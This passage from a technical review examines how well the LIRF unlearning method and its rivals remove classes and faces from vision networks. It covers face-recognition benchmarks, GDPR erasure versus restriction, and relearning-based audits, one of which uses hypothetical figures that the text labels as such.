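After LIRF, the network still recognised the five people it was supposed to forget more than half the time. SCRUB removed them completely but reduced accuracy on the other 95 slightly more. With 90 people to forget, SCRUB ruined the network's accuracy on the remaining ten, and LIRF was clearly better. GS-LoRA++, which Zhao and colleagues propose, freezes the network and trains small added matrices. It cut recognition of the people to be forgotten to 0% in all four cases and kept accuracy on everyone else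 within four points of the original.

When Zhao and colleagues allowed only four pictures per person, LIRF hardly forgot the smaller groups. Accuracy on them fell from 70.88% to 69.45% for five people and from 72.74% to 69.26% for ten. LIRF forgot more of the larger groups, where accuracy fell to 47.51% for 50 people and 1.85% for 90, but when it forgot 90, accuracy on the other ten people dropped to 16.95%.

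### How far the face results count against LIRF

The training budget was very small, and Zhao and colleagues say that it left LIRF severely underfitted. Zhao, Ni and colleagues' *Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models*, the conference paper that the 2025 work extends, gives the budget as 100 passes through a tenth of the training data, equivalent to ten passes through all of it. LIRF's own recipe is 20 passes through the whole deposit set, so in the face tests it saw half as many deposit pictures in total as its own recipe calls for, and only a tenth as many different ones.

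Retraining from scratch on the same budget reached 9.33% on the 95 people to be kept. When the retrained reference does this badly, the test mainly measures how fast a method works. Speed matters to an owner who receives removal requests every day, but much less to one who has a single licence dispute and can train for longer.

The table fits this explanation fairly well. When there are more people to forget, each pass contains more deposit pictures, so LIRF gets more training, and its remaining accuracy on those people falls from 55% to 3%, although going from five people to ten brought no improvement. The split may also matter. LIRF trained about half of the Face Transformer's parameters, compared with roughly 6% of ResNet-18's by the count given earlier, and nobody has shown that half works well for a transformer.

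LIRF was designed to work without a replay buffer, but Zhao and colleagues also gave it one, containing pictures of the people to be remembered. Accuracy on those people still fell by 6 points when LIRF forgot five others and by 13.5 points when it forgot fifty. The small losses on CIFAR-10 evidently don't carry over to every network and training schedule.

In a variant of the test that comes closer to LIRF's original constraint, Zhao and colleagues had the network forget 20 people in each of four rounds, with a replay buffer that contained no pictures of five of the people it was meant to remember. LIRF's accuracy on those five fell from 70.92% to 58.84% after one round and 28.64% after four. The final figure was the highest of any method, ahead of GS-LoRA++ at 23.94% and most of the others at less than 5%. But LIRF also recognised 45.40% of the pictures of the people it was meant to forget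 in the last round, so it may have preserved more simply because it had changed the network less.

*Forgetting Knowledge Localization and Isolation for Continual Forgetting of Pre-trained Vision Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports similar results for repeated forgetting. In four rounds of forgetting 20 people each with LIRF, accuracy on the people just forgotten was still 55.8%, 52.2%, 43.5% and 44.7%. The average was 49.1%, compared with 71.6% before forgetting and 1.6% for SCRUB. The corresponding LIRF average from Zhao and colleagues' figures is 47.4%.

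The agreement is weaker support than it looks because the two sets of results may not be independent. Yang and colleagues used the same face dataset, and their single-step LIRF results match Zhao and colleagues' figures after rounding. They also cite the earlier continual-forgetting paper, not Ye and colleagues, for LIRF. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *GS-LoRA*, had released the dataset, the trained Face Transformer and code for every baseline. Yang and colleagues may well have run that code, in which case any fault in its version of LIRF would appear in both papers. Both teams also ran four-round tests on ImageNet100, a set of ordinary photographs in 100 classes that is closer to LIRF's original setting, but neither lists LIRF in those results.

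Neither team reports reattaching the deposit module and measuring how much knowledge it restored. Both evaluated LIRF only as a permanent unlearning method. Their results suggest that deposit may work poorly on a small budget, but they don't show whether withdrawal works on a transformer.

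## How to judge whether the knowledge has left the network

An owner who has run LIRF might want to claim any of the following:

- The target network no longer names the removed classes.
- The target network holds no trace from which someone could recover them.
- The owner no longer has the knowledge in any form.

Low accuracy on the deposit set shows only that the network no longer labels those samples correctly, which is LIRF's main aim. Ye and colleagues ran one experiment in their main paper to look for recoverable traces of the knowledge. The owner still has the knowledge under LIRF, because they keep the deposit module to restore it.

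### What the stored module can do

A test for traces of the removed knowledge has to use the target network without the module. Successful withdrawal doesn't show that the target network kept the knowledge, because the module supplies the features for the removed classes. Withdrawal could work even if the target's own lower blocks passed on nothing useful about those classes.

The module can't make predictions by itself, but it lacks only the upper blocks, which every copy of the target network contains. Ye and colleagues join the two to plot the module's features. Anyone who obtains both the module and the target's weights has a working classifier for the removed classes, which weakens the case for storing the module as a safer substitute for the pictures.

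The module contains no photographs, which helps if the picture agency is worried about copies leaking. But if the agency wants the bird service to stop identifying the species in its photographs, the module is the part that matters most. The module needs the upper blocks to work, but giving it to a third party until the dispute ends would probably reassure the agency more.

The GDPR separates erasure of personal data, such as pictures of faces, under Article 17 from restriction of processing under Article 18. People can ask for restriction while, for example, the organisation checks whether their objection is justified. Meanwhile, the organisation may store the data but, with a few exceptions, may not use them without consent. Keeping a deposit module is much closer to restriction than to erasure, but it doesn't fully match restriction because LIRF has to train on the disputed pictures to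 make the module.

The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. In Opinion 28/2024, it considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting those data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. An owner would probably find it hard to argue that a module built to restore the recognition of particular people meets this standard.

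### Ye and colleagues' distillation test

Ye and colleagues looked for traces of the deposited knowledge in the target network by using it as a teacher for new networks on CIFAR-10. The students, a plain convolutional network and a ResNet-18, each copied either the teacher's logits or its attention maps. The table shows the students' accuracy on the deposited classes.

| Student and what it copied | Original network as teacher | Target made without the attention term | Target made with the attention term |
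|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, logits | 86.15% | 84.26% | 82.75% |
| Plain network, attention maps | 85.94% | 85.72% | 81.83% |
| ResNet-18, logits | 95.73% | 92.70% | 91.49% |
| ResNet-18, attention maps | 95.24% | 94.61% | 88.76% |

The attention term made the target a worse teacher in all four cases, by 1.2 to 5.9 points. This is the best evidence for including the term, which barely changed the target's own accuracy.

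Ye and colleagues point out that the students still did well because they also trained on the true labels. The paper reports no student trained on the labels without a teacher, so the table doesn't show how much any student learned from the target. A rough substitute for that missing baseline is the original network, which was trained directly on all ten classes and scored 94.60% on the deposited ones. If the students' training was comparable, the ResNet-18 that copied attention maps from the full target did about six points worse than it would have done without a teacher.

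On that reading, the target's responses misled its student. This makes the target harder to copy, but it may still hold the information. LIRF trains the target to respond in different places from the original network, so a student that copies it will tend to use the wrong parts of the picture. Ye and colleagues' supplement adds a test with data-free distillation, in which students learn without real pictures. This test suits the purpose better because the students get no true labels to make up for a poor teacher.

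### Signs of what the target kept

The target's accuracy on the preserved classes suggests that some knowledge from the deposit set remains. The target beat a network trained only on those classes by 0.49 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.49 points on the birds. The comparison put the target at a slight disadvantage, because it could still misclassify images as deposited classes. Ignoring its outputs for those classes would raise its lead to at least 1.64 and 5.06 points, judging by the recover network's accuracy on the preserved classes. The results come from single runs, and the target also had extra training, but they fit Ye and colleagues' intention to keep general knowledge learned from the deposit set.

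A network trained only on the preserved classes would never predict a removed class, so the benchmark for removal is about 0% accuracy on the removed classes rather than chance accuracy.

### Retraining the last layer

Later researchers have looked for traces of the forgotten classes by updating a small part of the network after forgetting and measuring how well it recognises those classes again. If updating only the last layer is enough to recover them, the layers below must still separate those classes to some degree.

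Zhao and colleagues did this with the Face Transformer. They retrained only the output layer, using pictures of everyone, including the forgotten people. When the forgetting had only masked the outputs for those people, accuracy on them returned to about 70% within 20 passes. When the forgetting had used their own method, GS-LoRA++, which changes the layers below, accuracy recovered more slowly and reached only about 17%, while accuracy on the other people fell. They included LIRF in their accuracy comparisons but not in this test.

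In *FG-OrIU*, Feng, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a new output layer in much the same way. Networks that had been through earlier forgetting methods recovered 15% to 70% of their original performance on the forgotten classes, though they give no separate figure for LIRF in the text. They also tried to reconstruct pictures from the last layer's features and scored their similarity to the real ones, with 1 being a perfect match. The reconstructions scored about 0.94 before forgetting, and between 0.34 and 0.75 after four earlier methods, none of them LIRF. They scored 0.01 or 0.02 after FG-OrIU, which pushes the features of forgotten classes away from the directions they used to occupy.

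Feng and colleagues describe this forgetting as irreversible. But a network that had never seen a particular face would still have learned to describe faces in general, so its features would probably allow a better reconstruction than a score near zero indicates. Such a score suggests that the method has scrambled the features for the people to be forgotten, rather than returned the network to the state it would have been in without them.

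Feng and colleagues found that LIRF also had trouble with the simpler task of naming what a picture shows. On ImageNet100, the network still recognised 29% to 43% of the pictures from the classes it was supposed to forget, while its accuracy on the remaining classes fell from about 90% to between 60% and 70%. They based their versions of all the competing methods on Zhao and colleagues' code, so these results don't independently confirm the poor results on faces.

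Retraining only the last layer could also miss traces in a LIRF target. The altered lower blocks might still pass on information about cars, but in a form that the frozen upper blocks can't use and so discard. An auditor would have to retrain the upper blocks too to find that information.

### Why recovery needs a comparison

A network can learn a class quickly even if it has never seen it before. General features that separate cats from trucks also help to separate cars from both, so a few pictures of cars may be enough. Ha, Park and Yoon (2025) measured how large this effect can be in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. They averaged a network's features over five pictures of a forgotten class and used the average to rebuild that class's output. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained without the class then recognised 58.70%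 of the class's pictures.

Ha and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods, not including LIRF. Recovery was 99.98% after the Boundary Expand method, far above the retrained reference. It was 64.08% after training on random labels, which is also part of LIRF's removal step, and this was only about five points above the reference. Without the reference, 64% would have looked like strong evidence that the network still held knowledge of the class.

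Their own method, Spotter, scatters the features of the forgotten class, which reduced recovery to 0.24%. This is much lower than the reference, so the class is harder to learn for a network treated with Spotter than for one that had never seen it. Ha and colleagues argue that retraining is a limited standard for removing a whole class, because it removes the effect of particular samples but not the concept. Recovery below the reference is an advantage for an owner who wants to stop anyone from adding a face back into a recognition system, but it counts against a claim that the network is as if the pictures had never been used.

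Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, based their audit on comparison with a retrained reference. Their test uses no real pictures. It generates artificial features, selects some by the network's confidence, and uses them to update the last layer. They tested ten methods, again not including LIRF, and also ran Ha and colleagues' five-picture test. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten possible choices of that class.

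| Network | Before relearning | After the test without real pictures | After the five-picture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 32.7% | 10.5% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% | 1.4% |
| Random labels | 12.8% | 71.6% | 41.5% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% | 75.9% |

SCRUB and the distillation-based method DELETE both looked perfect before relearning. Afterwards, SCRUB was level with the reference or below it, while DELETE had recovered almost completely. Training on random labels also left much more to recover than the reference did. This is a concern for LIRF, which uses random labels too, but it combines them with other losses and changes only the lower blocks, so its result could be quite different.

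The five-picture test gave 10.5% for the retrained reference here and 58.70% for the one in Ha and colleagues' paper, although both used the same dataset and type of network. The choice of classes and settings evidently affects the result a great deal, so an auditor has to run the reference under the same conditions as the target rather than use a figure from another paper.

A classifier may even relearn forgotten material without training on it again. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied networks that had unlearned individual pictures. Further training on only the retained pictures raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from about 50% to nearly 100%, while a network retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%. If whole classes behave the same way, routine updates could accidentally restore the bird service's knowledge of disputed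 species.

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights helps to predict resistance to relearning. LIRF leaves most of the weights unchanged, so the knowledge it removes may be easier to relearn, although a large change in the few remaining weights could compensate.

An auditor should also check the retained data. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used random labels to apply 100 successive removal requests to a six-billion-parameter language model. At a low learning rate, accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 0.4%, then returned to 80.5% after brief training on that text. At a learning rate ten times higher, it recovered to only 4.3%, but this was because the model no longer worked, and accuracy on the retained text also stayed below 3%.

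### An audit for a LIRF target

An owner can test LIRF by comparing how the target network, without its deposit module, and a reference network retrained without the removed classes relearn those classes. The reference should have the same architecture and training schedule as the original network. The owner then retrains the same layers of both networks on the same few labelled pictures of each removed class, for the same number of passes, and measures accuracy on other pictures that neither network has trained on.

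A useful third network to test is the original with its outputs for the removed classes blocked, since its knowledge of those classes is hidden but otherwise intact. If this network recovers those classes no better than the reference does, the test is too weak or too generous to detect remaining knowledge. The owner has to run this check before deleting the original.

Testing LIRF requires one more control because the method deliberately retains general knowledge learned from the deposit set, which could also speed up relearning. The auditor can teach all the networks classes that none of them has seen. If the target network learns those faster too, at least part of its advantage in relearning comes from general knowledge.

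Suppose an owner removes aeroplanes, cars and birds from a CIFAR-10 classifier and uses bottles, clocks and roses as the new classes. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| Network | Removed classes before relearning | Removed classes after relearning | New classes after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, outputs blocked | 0% | 92% | 62% |
| Target network | 12% | 78% | 60% |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 55% | 57% |

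The target ends 23 points above the reference on the removed classes, but only 3 points above it on the new ones. General knowledge might therefore explain about 3 of the 23 points, and the other 20 suggest a trace specific to aeroplanes, cars and birds. If three references trained from different random starting points scored 52%, 55% and 58%, chance would be unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The owner could say that the target no longer reliably names the removed classes, but not that the knowledge has left it.

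Final accuracy is a better measure here than improvement. The target improves by only 11 points more than the reference (66 against 55) because the target already got 12% right at the start. Dehghani and colleagues' relearning score is based on improvement, so it would understate how much knowledge remains in a LIRF target that still recognises some of the removed pictures.

If the target had finished at 56%, this test would have shown no sign of a specific trace. Dehghani and colleagues caution that a failure to relearn doesn't prove complete erasure, and a test that retrains more layers might still succeed. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with the last layer alone and with all the upper blocks, checking each time that accuracy on the preserved classes has not dropped.

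The main practical obstacle is that the reference requires the preservation set, which LIRF assumes the owner doesn't have. The owner can instead test the whole procedure on a similar public dataset, using the same architecture and settings. A good result would be evidence that the method works under those conditions, but it would not show that the knowledge has left the deployed network.
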